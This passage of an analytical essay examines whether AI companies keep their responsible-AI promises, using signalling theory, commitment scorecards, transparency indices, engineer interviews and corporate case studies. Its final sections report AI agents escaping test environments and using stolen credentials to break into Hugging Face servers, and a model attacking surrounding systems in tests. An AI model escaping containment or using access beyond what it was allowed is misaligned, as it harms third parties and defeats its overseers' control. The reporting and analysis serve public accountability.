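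The same checks can cost insincere firms more because those firms risk getting caught. Suppose the paperwork costs every firm 6, and a firm that breaks its promise also has a 30 percent chance of getting caught and losing 30. Its expected cost rises by 9 to 15, compared with 6 for a firm that keeps its promise. This result is fragile, as the table shows.

| Situation | Benefit | Cost to sincere firms | Cost to insincere firms | Who signs |
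|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 10 | 1 | 1 | Everyone |
| A high fee for everyone | 10 | 12 | 12 | Nobody |
| Checks that catch 30% of offenders | 10 | 6 | 15 | Only sincere firms |
| Checks that catch 10% of offenders | 10 | 6 | 9 | Everyone |
| Checks that catch 30%, and a more prestigious pledge | 16 | 6 | 15 | Everyone |

Cheating becomes worthwhile again once the chance of getting caught drops below about 13 percent. Signing also becomes more valuable if customers learn to trust the pledge, and when the benefit reaches 16, insincere firms start signing again unless the checks become stricter.

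"Sincere" and "insincere" here refer to what it would cost a firm to pass the checks, not to its intentions. An insincere firm has not done the work and would find passing expensive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) similarly argues that outsiders cannot detect AI developers' intentions, so they should look for signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a weak gazelle could not do it. Bright colours are a less reliable signal of poison, since harmless frogs can have them too. Likewise, a bank that lets outsiders run its credit model and test its explanations gives a more reliable signal than one that puts a "responsible AI" badge on its website.

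The amount a company spends to show commitment matters less than how much harder the same step would be for a company that isn't committed. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four kinds of costly signal: public commitments that are embarrassing to abandon, money spent at the start, costs that continue into the future, and upfront costs that a company can later recover. Its example of the last is investment in more interpretable models. But a very rich company can pay for a testing laboratory whether or not it means to act on the results. The laboratory becomes better evidence if the company also has to publish what it finds, because bad results would then hurt a careless developer more than a careful one.

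Long and polished documents have become weaker evidence of commitment. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made sophisticated descriptions of a company's technology so easy to produce that they take about the same effort whether or not the technology exists. The same presumably holds for responsible AI reports.

Several penalties can together deter overclaiming, even if none is enough alone. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026), which deals with AI agents that advertise their abilities to one another, adds up the burdens of proving a claim and passing a screening and the later damage to the agent's reputation. Overclaiming is no longer worthwhile when the total exceeds what the agent would gain by it.

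Some evidence comes from Responsible Care, a programme run by the US chemical industry's trade association. Before 2002, it had no outside certification and no penalties for poor performance. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because firms' opportunism can outweigh the pressure to conform. The cost argument predicts this result when membership costs good and bad performers the same.

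### Five questions to ask of a promise

Combining the test of power with the cost argument gives five questions that a reader can put to any promise of responsible AI.

1. Does the promise name an act? It should specify who will do what, for whom and by when, without hedges such as "appropriate".
2. Can someone stop a product over it? The best evidence is a product that somebody did stop or delay. An organisation chart is weaker.
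3. Does keeping it cost anything, such as money, time or a lost sale? If a promise only describes what the company would do anyway, it may still be useful to customers, but it does not show how the company would act under pressure.
4. Can outsiders check? They need access to the system or its records, and the freedom to publish what they find. The company should not be able to pick a friendly checker.
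5. What follows a breach or a revision? A company that can quietly edit its promise never has to break it.

Documents alone cannot answer the question about outside checks. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with a model in which a vendor sells an AI system to a customer such as a bank. The vendor chooses how open the system is to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The bank requires a minimum level of openness before it buys, and afterwards decides how closely to monitor the system. The vendor pays a penalty only if somebody has evidence of harm. It therefore provides only the minimum openness, because any more would cost money and make a penalty more likely. Its spending on preventing harm depends on how much it fears exposure.

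In the worked example, the system has a 60 percent chance of causing harm if the vendor does nothing. If changing vendors would be very expensive, the bank hardly monitors the system because it could do little about what it found, and the risk falls only to 37 percent. If changing vendors is easier, the risk falls to 27 percent, and adding strong independent audits reduces it to zero. Audits less than half as strong would also reduce it to zero, even with the bank locked in. The vendor is equally open to the bank's own inspection in all these cases, so that openness alone does not show whether the risk is 37 percent or zero. The numbers are illustrative, but the mechanism is plausible wherever the vendor controls most of the evidence.

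### Rewriting "our AI is explainable"

"Our AI is explainable" is a principle and not yet a commitment. A bank could promise this instead:

> When our credit model leads us to refuse a loan, we will write to the applicant within ten working days, giving the main reasons and a change in income, debts or the amount requested that would have led the model to approve the loan. Every quarter, an auditor chosen by the national consumer association will draw 500 of these letters at random, rerun the model with the stated change, and publish how often it approves the loan. If it approves fewer than 95 percent, we will stop using the model until it passes a new test, and pay €100 to everyone it refused that quarter. The head of risk control can stop the model sooner, and the lending division cannot overrule that decision. We will publish any change to this promise 90 days before it takes effect, next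 to the old wording.

The table compares the slogan and the new promise with Google's council.

| Question | "Our AI is explainable" | Google's council | The rewritten promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name an act? | No | Yes: four meetings and a planned report | Yes: a letter with set contents in ten working days |
| Can someone stop a product? | No | No | Yes: the head of risk control |
| Does keeping it cost anything? | No | Very little | Yes: letters, audits and perhaps lost business |
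| Can outsiders check? | No | Only whether the meetings and report took place | Yes: an auditor the bank does not choose |
| What follows a breach or a revision? | Nothing | Nothing: Google ended it with a note | A halt and payments; 90 days' notice of changes |

The audit costs a careless bank far more than a careful one. A bank whose stated changes would work in 97 percent of cases will rarely fail a test of 500 letters, but one whose changes would work in only 90 percent will almost never pass. If a bank that refuses 20,000 people a quarter failed, it would owe €2 million and have to lend without its model. A bank that doubts its own explanations would therefore do better not to sign.

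The promise still has a weakness, because the auditor tests the stated change but not the "main reasons". Checking whether those reasons match what the model computes takes a different kind of test. The promise also doesn't cover whether the reasons are fair.

### Where the questions mislead

Some organisations fail the test although they behave well. A small lender might explain every refusal carefully and never mention it in public. Because it has made no promise, it gets no credit on the five questions, and outsiders should conclude that they don't know whether it is committed. Biddle and colleagues likewise leave open what to infer when a company that doesn't advertise its ethics refuses to answer questions about them.

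They are stricter with companies that do advertise. They argue that such a company has a duty to answer questions in good faith, and that silence is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to suspect ethics washing. That seems fair for a company with a press office, but less so for a firm of ten people. They also treat detailed and favourable answers as good evidence that an office is genuine. If fluent text takes almost no effort to produce, answers should count only where they include something a journalist can verify, such as the date the office rejected a model.

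An unused veto is also ambiguous. The ethics office may be afraid to refuse anything, or engineers may fix their models beforehand because they expect a refusal. Early drafts and emails could show which is true, but outsiders seldom see them.

Other organisations pass without deserving to. Under the rewritten promise, the bank could tell someone who asked for €20,000 that the model would have approved €500. That is true, and the auditor would accept it, but it is useless to a person who needs a car. Burnat and Davidson warn that auditors and the firms they audit can share an interest in looking rigorous, in which case an audit adds little to the vendor's fear of exposure. Rosenstock illustrates the general problem with a colonial government that paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Companies would similarly write promises to suit the five questions if customers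 and journalists began to use them.

The consumer association's auditor could make this harder by changing part of the test each year without notice, and by calling some of the refused applicants to ask whether they had been able to use the advice. But a bank can also pass by promising little. It might explain its loan refusals perfectly and say nothing about the software that sets interest rates or freezes accounts on suspicion of fraud. An outsider would need a list of every system the bank uses to make decisions about people to notice the gap, and the rewritten promise does not oblige the bank to publish one.

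## What companies did after promising

Outsiders can rarely watch a company build an AI system, so most checks on its promises start from what it has published. Researchers have also asked employees, whose accounts are mostly less favorable to the companies than the published record.

### Twenty-four companies in 2021

In an early check, de Laat searched the web for anything the 24 committed companies had published about putting their principles into practice. Seven, including Apple, Samsung and Sony, had published nothing. Fourteen, including those seven, had announced no change in how they governed AI, and another two had only made their teams more diverse. The other eight had each set up an ethics committee, and three of these (SAP, Salesforce and DeepMind) had also appointed a panel of outside advisers.

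Half of the 24 companies had produced no training material and no software for responsible AI. Most of the others had done a little, such as a staff course on bias. Google, Microsoft and IBM were far ahead, having given away software that measures bias in a model, helps to explain its outputs, or protects the model and its data from attack. IBM offered about ten techniques for reducing bias, most of them as working programs.

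De Laat concluded that the charge of "mere ethics washing" did not apply to these three companies. That conclusion depends on De Laat's definition of ethics washing as a show that produces nothing of value and is meant to ward off regulation, which means one useful product is enough to clear a company. Biddle and colleagues instead compare a company's conduct with what it signals. By that standard, a company that gives away a bias test but never runs it on its own products could still be ethics washing.

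### Whether anyone uses the tools

Releasing a tool does not show that anyone uses it. De Laat asked whether the new committees and tools had made any product more responsible or stopped any project, but admitted that it was impossible to tell from the companies' publications, which described procedures and not results. The companies also had commercial reasons to give the software away. Outside programmers might improve it, and it might become the industry standard or draw customers to paid services. Better evidence would be a list of products that a company had tested for bias before launch, with the results and any resulting changes.

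Engineers will use such tools only if they think the problem is theirs to solve. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source projects and universities. They often thought the questions in responsible AI guidelines lay outside their power, ability or responsibility. One reason is that developers assemble modern AI systems from ready-made modules that pass between many people. Someone who writes a face detection module may never learn whether a customer uses it to sort holiday photographs or to pick out people at a demonstration, and so cannot say much about the harm it might do.

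Some companies also paid for research. IBM gave $20 million over ten years to a technology ethics laboratory at the University of Notre Dame, Amazon put $10 million over three years into a US programme on fairness in AI, and Facebook gave $7.5 million over five years to an institute in Munich. Each company's contribution comes to between $1.5 million and $3.3 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size.

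Donig tracked what she calls the responsible tech workforce for the advocacy group All Tech Is Human. *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* reports that roles such as AI ethicist and algorithmic auditor made up 58 percent of jobs in this workforce in 2021 but only 8 percent in 2025, when technical compliance jobs dominated. Because these are shares, the number of ethicists may have fallen by less, or not at all if the field grew fast enough. The change is also not clearly for the worse, since a compliance officer who can delay a launch may protect the public better than an ethicist whom engineers can ignore.

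### Scoring the promises to the White House

In August 2025, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* provided a more exact test. The 16 companies had made eight commitments, such as testing models before release and guarding them against theft. The researchers divided these into 30 indicators, each quoting part of the original text. They gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications up to 31 December 2024 showed it had met, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analyses.

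The companies averaged 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3 percent (25 of 30 points), and Apple lowest, with 13.3 percent (4 of 30), though Apple had signed only in July 2024. Average scores varied greatly by commitment.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
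| Sharing information on risks | 4 | 53% |
| Attacking one's own models to find flaws (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the study is inconsistent about Palantir, a data analysis company. The abstract gives an average of 17 percent, with 11 companies, including Palantir, at zero. But the results table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 23 percent and leaves 10 companies at zero.

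Under these rules, a company that publishes nothing scores zero even if it has done everything it promised. The researchers defend this by arguing that the companies made their promises in public and can decide what to disclose. But only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, included a promise to publish information. That commitment also has the most indicators, so it counts for more than twice as much as weight security in the overall score.

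A company has a good reason not to describe how it protects its model weights, since the description might help a thief. Many of the zeros for weight security may therefore reflect caution, although OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic did describe some of their precautions. But rewards for reporting flaws work only if outsiders know about them, so a company that has never announced such a reward probably does not offer one. Eight companies scored zero for these rewards, which is stronger evidence of a broken promise than the ten or 11 zeros for weight security. One of the eight, Salesforce, did reward people for finding flaws in its software, but had not specified that its AI systems were included.

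The scoring rules also made some companies look better than they were. Eight of the 16 companies did not make models that produce sound or images, yet they got all four points for marking such content. A company with 11 points, including those four, would score 37 percent, but 27 percent if the researchers had left that commitment out. The researchers also gave credit for good steps without deducting points for conduct that went against a commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation on them.

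Vague promises are hard to score. Two of the researchers independently judged all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team then settled the rest. About half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing at random in that proportion would have agreed about half the time. The scorers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect. A gap of one or two indicators between companies, such as Google's one-indicator lead over Microsoft, means little.

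Larger gaps are more informative. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safe development of the most advanced AI, took the top six places and averaged 74.4 percent. The other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent. Part of this gap is probably because some of those ten mostly do not develop models, so several commitments hardly applied to them.

The scores do not show whether signing changed what the companies did. All 16 reported what their models could do, but they already had reason to do that to sell them. Only Google and Inflection got the point for giving their trust and safety teams real power or resources, and OpenAI, the highest scorer, did not. To measure the effect of the promise, researchers would have to compare the companies' practices before and after they signed, or with those of similar companies that never signed.

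### Three editions of the Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers only disclosure. Researchers at Stanford and other universities use it to score developers of foundation models (large models that can be adapted to many purposes) on 100 indicators. One indicator in the first edition was whether a developer disclosed the wages of the people who prepare its data, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024).

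| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Source of the information | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | Reports by seven companies, researchers' search for six | 40.7 | 95 |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a change in procedure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) explains that the researchers began asking companies for reports, and that companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Some of it was easy to supply. Several companies, for example, simply stated that they did not use human labour to create training data. The public learned more, but the companies may not have changed anything except what they disclosed.

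The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret because the researchers had revised the indicators. They added new topics and made several indicators stricter, so that a company would earn a point only for useful information (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). A company could therefore disclose as much as before and still lose points. Scoring the same disclosures against both lists would have shown how much of the fall came from the new indicators.

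The group of companies had changed as well. Four newcomers scored poorly, with DeepSeek at 32, Alibaba at 26, and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, which removes roughly half of the apparent fall. Five companies from the 2024 edition were also missing, which makes the comparison even rougher. Only seven of the 23 companies the researchers contacted (30 percent) agreed to submit a report, compared with 74 percent the year before. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score higher, so some of the lost points may reflect less effort on the questionnaire.

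Some companies did become more secretive, and their cases are better evidence of a decline than the averages. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model and the resulting carbon emissions, but in 2025 it did not. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model, and that Google published the documentation for Gemini 2.5 only after a long delay. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. Mistral's fell further, from 55 to 18, but Mistral had also stopped submitting its own report.

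The ranking within 2025 is more reliable, since every company was scored on the same indicators. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition. It was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it, and to give outsiders such as auditors access to it. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's transparency mostly reflects how much it cares about transparency, but its customers may also influence it. A bank that buys a model has to answer to regulators for it and can refuse to sign a contract without documentation, while someone who uses a free chatbot has no such leverage.

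Open models can be poorly documented too. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download the weights of their flagship models, yet they averaged only 30. The December 2025 edition was still the latest as of July 2026, by which time several of these companies had replaced the models it scored.

### The same companies on different measures

Several companies appear in more than one of these studies, and their positions vary considerably.

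| Company | Published measures, early 2021 | White House commitments, end of 2024 | Transparency Index, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Extensive | 53% | 95, the highest |
| Google | Extensive | 77% | Middle group |
| Microsoft | Extensive | 73% | Not scored |
| Amazon | Some explanation tools | 67% | Middle group |
| Meta | An ethics team and some tools | 67% | 31, middle group |
| OpenAI | Not covered | 83% | Middle group |
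| Anthropic | Not covered | 80% | Middle group |
| Apple | None found | 13% | Not scored |

IBM is the clearest example of how much a company's rating depends on what researchers ask. A large part of the Transparency Index covers the data and computing power that go into a model, and IBM documents these unusually well. In the White House study, it scored 86 percent for public reporting but got no points for red-teaming, security of model weights or rewards for reporting flaws. IBM's customers could think it the most open company in the industry or an average one, depending on which study they read.

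The five Frontier Model Forum members in the Index did well on the White House commitments but ranked in the middle on transparency. Wan and colleagues suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one. That would fit the cost-benefit argument, since a company would benefit from disclosing enough to avoid bad press, but not much from disclosing more.

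All three studies nevertheless found very large differences between companies. This counts against the claim that no AI company does anything after making promises. It also counts against companies that excuse their secrecy by saying nobody in the industry discloses such things. For instance, at least one company met each of the three indicators for weight security, so companies can disclose something about each without giving away the whole system.

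### What employees describe

Published documents cannot show whether anyone inside a company follows them. In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on responsible AI in some form at 19 organisations (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2020). More than half did this work alone. Eleven did it in addition to their official job, and volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews.

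Most of these organisations acted only under outside pressure, typically after disastrous press coverage. Some employees learned to use this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several companies formed a full-time team only after volunteers had looked into possible bias in a model about to go into use. A few organisations did better, reviewing their systems for such problems in advance and spreading the work over several teams.

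These interviews, conducted while Google, Microsoft and IBM were releasing their tools, suggest that many organisations lacked people with the time and authority to use them. But the evidence has limits. The researchers found some participants by asking earlier ones to recommend others, 21 of the 26 were in the United States, and people who volunteer for such work may be unusually frustrated with their employers. The evidence is also seven years old.

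*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) studied employees whose job was to bring ethics into product development. Its main finding was that policies, practices and outcomes were "decoupled". For example, a company might have a policy of testing for bias, but its engineers might skip the test before a deadline, or run it and launch the product regardless of the result. The employees also struggled to get ethics prioritised, and they personally bore the risk of pushing for it.

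The most recent of these studies suggests that the problem persists. Vlasceanu and Collins (2026), in *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, analysed interviews with AI and software engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities. All the participants were aware of ethical problems but lacked the power to act on them. One said of the concerns engineers had that "none of them get raised". The study names five obstacles:

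- Engineers work far from the people their systems affect, so responsibility is spread too thinly.
- Tools and checklists take the place of ethical judgement.
- Managers reward speed more than rigour.
- Commercial pressure wears down people's motivation over time.
- Companies ask engineers to make ethical judgements for which they have no training.

Vlasceanu and Collins call the result "compliance theatre", meaning the documents and tools signal responsibility without providing it. In the University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), Vlasceanu says engineers who raise concerns suffer professionally. If so, the number of complaints would be a poor measure of a company's conduct, because the worst employers might record the fewest.

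The finding is plausible but rests on what engineers said about themselves and their employers. Few people would tell an interviewer that they did not care about ethics, and blaming the organisation is more comfortable than blaming oneself for staying silent. The university announced the results without saying how many engineers took part, and the researchers plan a larger survey to test the findings. They conclude that more ethics training for engineers will not fix the problem. It could still ease one of the five obstacles they identified, the lack of training, but it would not change the incentives.

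A survey by the consultancy EY points in the same direction. Gonzalez (2026) reported in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* that 47 percent of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its own governance processes to deploy AI faster. One such case in a hundred projects would be enough for a "yes", so the figure doesn't measure how many projects skipped their reviews. EY also sells advice on governance and benefits if companies worry about it. Still, the respondents were admitting to something embarrassing, and an organisation that bypassed its rules could have published the same policy as one that followed them.

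Disclosure can therefore understate or overstate what a company does. A company may protect its model weights well and get no credit because it doesn't say so, or it may publish an excellent procedure that its engineers ignore. Researchers could check the scores and the interviews against each other by asking engineers the same questions at companies with very different scores, such as IBM and xAI. But people who criticise their employer usually want to remain anonymous, and once an interviewer hides the company's name, nobody can tell whether a score of 95 goes with better practice than a score of 14.

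## What companies did when keeping a promise was costly

Scores and interviews are weak evidence of what a company does when a promise conflicts with something it wants. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all faced such conflicts in public, and between them they dropped one promise, weakened another and kept at least one at considerable expense.

### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google made its best-known commitment, a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons meant to injure people, in response to an employee revolt over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract involving drone footage. Employees objected because the Pentagon wanted AI to help weapons systems identify targets. Google then let the contract lapse. It also ruled out technologies "that gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms" and technologies that undermine human rights.

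In October 2018, soon after making the pledge, Google withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. It said it did so partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and partly because it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the pledge. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) quotes a blog post explaining the change by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president. They wrote that there was a "global competition" for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They also wrote that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security". When the news agency AFP asked about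 the change, a spokesperson pointed to the post, which did not mention the old promises.

The explanation gives a reason for working with democratic governments, but not for dropping these limits. Google could have kept refusing to build surveillance tools that violate international norms and still sold translation, logistics or cyberdefence to democratic governments. If it had come to think the weapons ban was too broad, it could have narrowed the ban and said which weapons it now considered acceptable.

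*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the US privacy group EPIC, connected the change with politics, noting that President Trump had just overturned his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. The timing suggests a link, but Google's pledge had always been voluntary, so the end of that order did not release the company from any obligation. The new administration may still have made military work more attractive, or refusing it more awkward.

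Google removed the pledge publicly, which is better than ignoring it in secret, and the removal does not show that Google had built a forbidden weapon while the pledge stood. But it left outsiders with no definite commitment to hold Google to. The pledge had lasted more than six years and included no rules for changing it. A notice period would at least have given employees, who had won the pledge, time to object.

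### Moving, closing and dismissing

Companies can also leave their principles unchanged while removing the people who were supposed to apply them. Google parted with the two leaders of its Ethical AI team, Timnit Gebru in December 2020 and Margaret Mitchell in February 2021, during a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google said Gebru had resigned, but she said it had fired her. Meta disbanded its Responsible Innovation team in 2022 and broke up its Responsible AI team in 2023, moving most of its members to generative AI. Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team in 2023 but kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules.

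None of these companies had promised to keep a particular team, so it is hard to call the closures breaches. Whether they did damage depends on who took over the work and with what authority. Google's more recent changes illustrate this, because the company had explained why the location of such a team matters. In *Building for our AI future*, a note to employees in April 2024, Pichai announced that responsible AI teams would move from Google's research division to DeepMind, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". He expected the change to make responsibility clearer at every level.

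A little over two years later, Google moved in the opposite direction. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that a team of roughly 90 people working on AI responsibility would move from DeepMind to global affairs, which is closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds that they feared losing access.

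A safety team inside DeepMind works for managers who want to release models, so the team may find it easier to disagree with them after moving outside. But a department that defends the company before legislators also has reasons to prefer good news. By Pichai's 2024 reasoning, greater distance from the models is itself a drawback. Much depends on whether the team still sees new models before their release, and whether DeepMind has to wait for the team's answer.

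OpenAI's case is similar but odder. On 17 August 2026, Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* that the company had closed the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had announced that its next model might have dangerous abilities, and a day later it announced that it had slowed its training. Several senior people had also left, including the heads of ethics and of safety systems.

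OpenAI continued to assess such risks after the closure. It finished assessing the new model by 1 September and decided against releasing another before the end of the month. Outsiders do not know whether the people doing this work can disagree with management as freely as a separate team could.

### The three dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026, Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The three published a letter to the company's safety oversight groups, urging OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models. They also worried that the dismissals would make colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

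The two sides agree on very little. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a security incident, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on the promise about monitoring and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

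OpenAI denied this. In the statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found that the three violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said, as Chan reported, that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but it did not say what information was involved.

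Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared something they should not have, and may have done so because they thought safety required it. Any company that lets in outside investigators needs rules about what employees can tell them, and it can enforce those rules without being hostile to safety. But a rule about sensitive information is easy to enforce selectively. It would help to see the policy, the messages, and what happened to employees who shared similar material with a customer or an investor. Without that information, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI broke its promise about outside monitoring. They are somewhat better evidence that keeping the promise has become riskier for the employees who do the work, since the next person who gets a question from METR will probably hesitate to answer.

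### What a company safety framework is

A company safety framework is conditional, unlike Google's pledge, which named things the company would never do. The company lists dangerous abilities that its models might acquire, defines thresholds for them, and sets out what precautions it will take when a model crosses one. Anthropic first published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework that December.

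OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach "Critical", the top cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. The first is to find, without human help, unknown security flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks of every severity on them. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only the level below, "High".

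Such a framework is more specific than "AI should be safe", but the company writes the definitions, runs the tests and decides whether the precautions are good enough. It can also rewrite the framework. So a reader learns most about the framework when a model reaches a threshold and the company is in a hurry.

### OpenAI's slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed to complete a task. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible, and OpenAI has since deactivated the unreleased one. OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environments at least three times in three weeks, according to *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* (Constantin,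 2026), though OpenAI had deliberately lowered the safeguards for those tests.

Meanwhile OpenAI was preparing a stronger model, Astra, which was not involved in the break-in. The table shows what the company did and the reasons it gave. Reinforcement learning, a term used in the table, is training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

| When (2026) | What OpenAI did | Its main reason |
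|---|---|---|
| Right after the break-in | Stopped research runs in which advanced models could execute code or use internet tools, then let them resume case by case | The break-in |
| After the break-in | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release | To secure its research systems and monitor more of the training |
| 7 August | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
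| 18 August | Said that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold | It wanted more evidence that its models were behaving as intended |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run it had paused | New safety and security requirements were in place |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra, rated Critical | It judged the safeguards sufficient |
| 28 September | Confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" |

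In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that these steps came with "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about 20 units of computing power for every 100 used by the monitored models. It expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm was false.

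### Framework, break-in or pressure

OpenAI's preparedness framework best explains the restrictions of 7 August. OpenAI had defined the Critical level in advance, and its tests suggested that Astra might have reached it. The company then slowed the work until better safeguards were in place, "as required by the company's preparedness framework" (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It acted before it was certain, and did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

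The framework explains the two-week pause less well. The pause covered several models, but OpenAI had rated only Astra as possibly Critical. In its August statement, OpenAI gave both the break-in and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, but its *Path to Astra* (2026) connected the pause to the break-in, as did Fortune (2026). Without the break-in, OpenAI would probably have tightened security around Astra and kept training its other models.

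Earlier, in June 2025, when OpenAI's models were approaching the High threshold for biology, the company described stronger safeguards, more testing and consultations with outside experts, but no comparable pause in training. The comparison is imperfect because High is a lower threshold than Critical, but it suggests that the framework by itself leads OpenAI to add precautions, and that the company paused training only because of an embarrassing accident.

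OpenAI more or less conceded that its framework had gaps. It said it needed an approach extending "beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the document, most of which dated from 2023. The framework defines its Critical level by what a model can do, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm without having reached that level.

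Outside pressure is harder to separate from the break-in, because much of it was a response to it. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down or suspend their models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders was threatening action in the Senate. Pressure from OpenAI's own staff may have mattered as much. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more OpenAI researchers would have left without a pause.

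But OpenAI was also under pressure to go faster, because it was competing with Anthropic and both companies expected to sell shares to the public. Investors might have punished a second break-in more than a two-week delay, in which case the cautious choice also served the company's interests. Nobody outside the company can tell how much each reason mattered. Internal messages from July, written before the bill and the senator's threat, would be the best evidence.

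### Releasing one model and withholding the next

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after saying that it might be Critical. The company published some of its reasons, which is a partial answer to anyone who suspects that it simply completed a checklist and carried on. It built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the break-in, and checked whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards switched off, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

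Those are large improvements, but the second result means that about one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI relied on other layers of protection to catch those requests, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the release came with significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. The tests were OpenAI's own, and it had designed the first set around an accident it already understood. They show that Astra would probably not repeat that accident, but they show much less about what else it might do.

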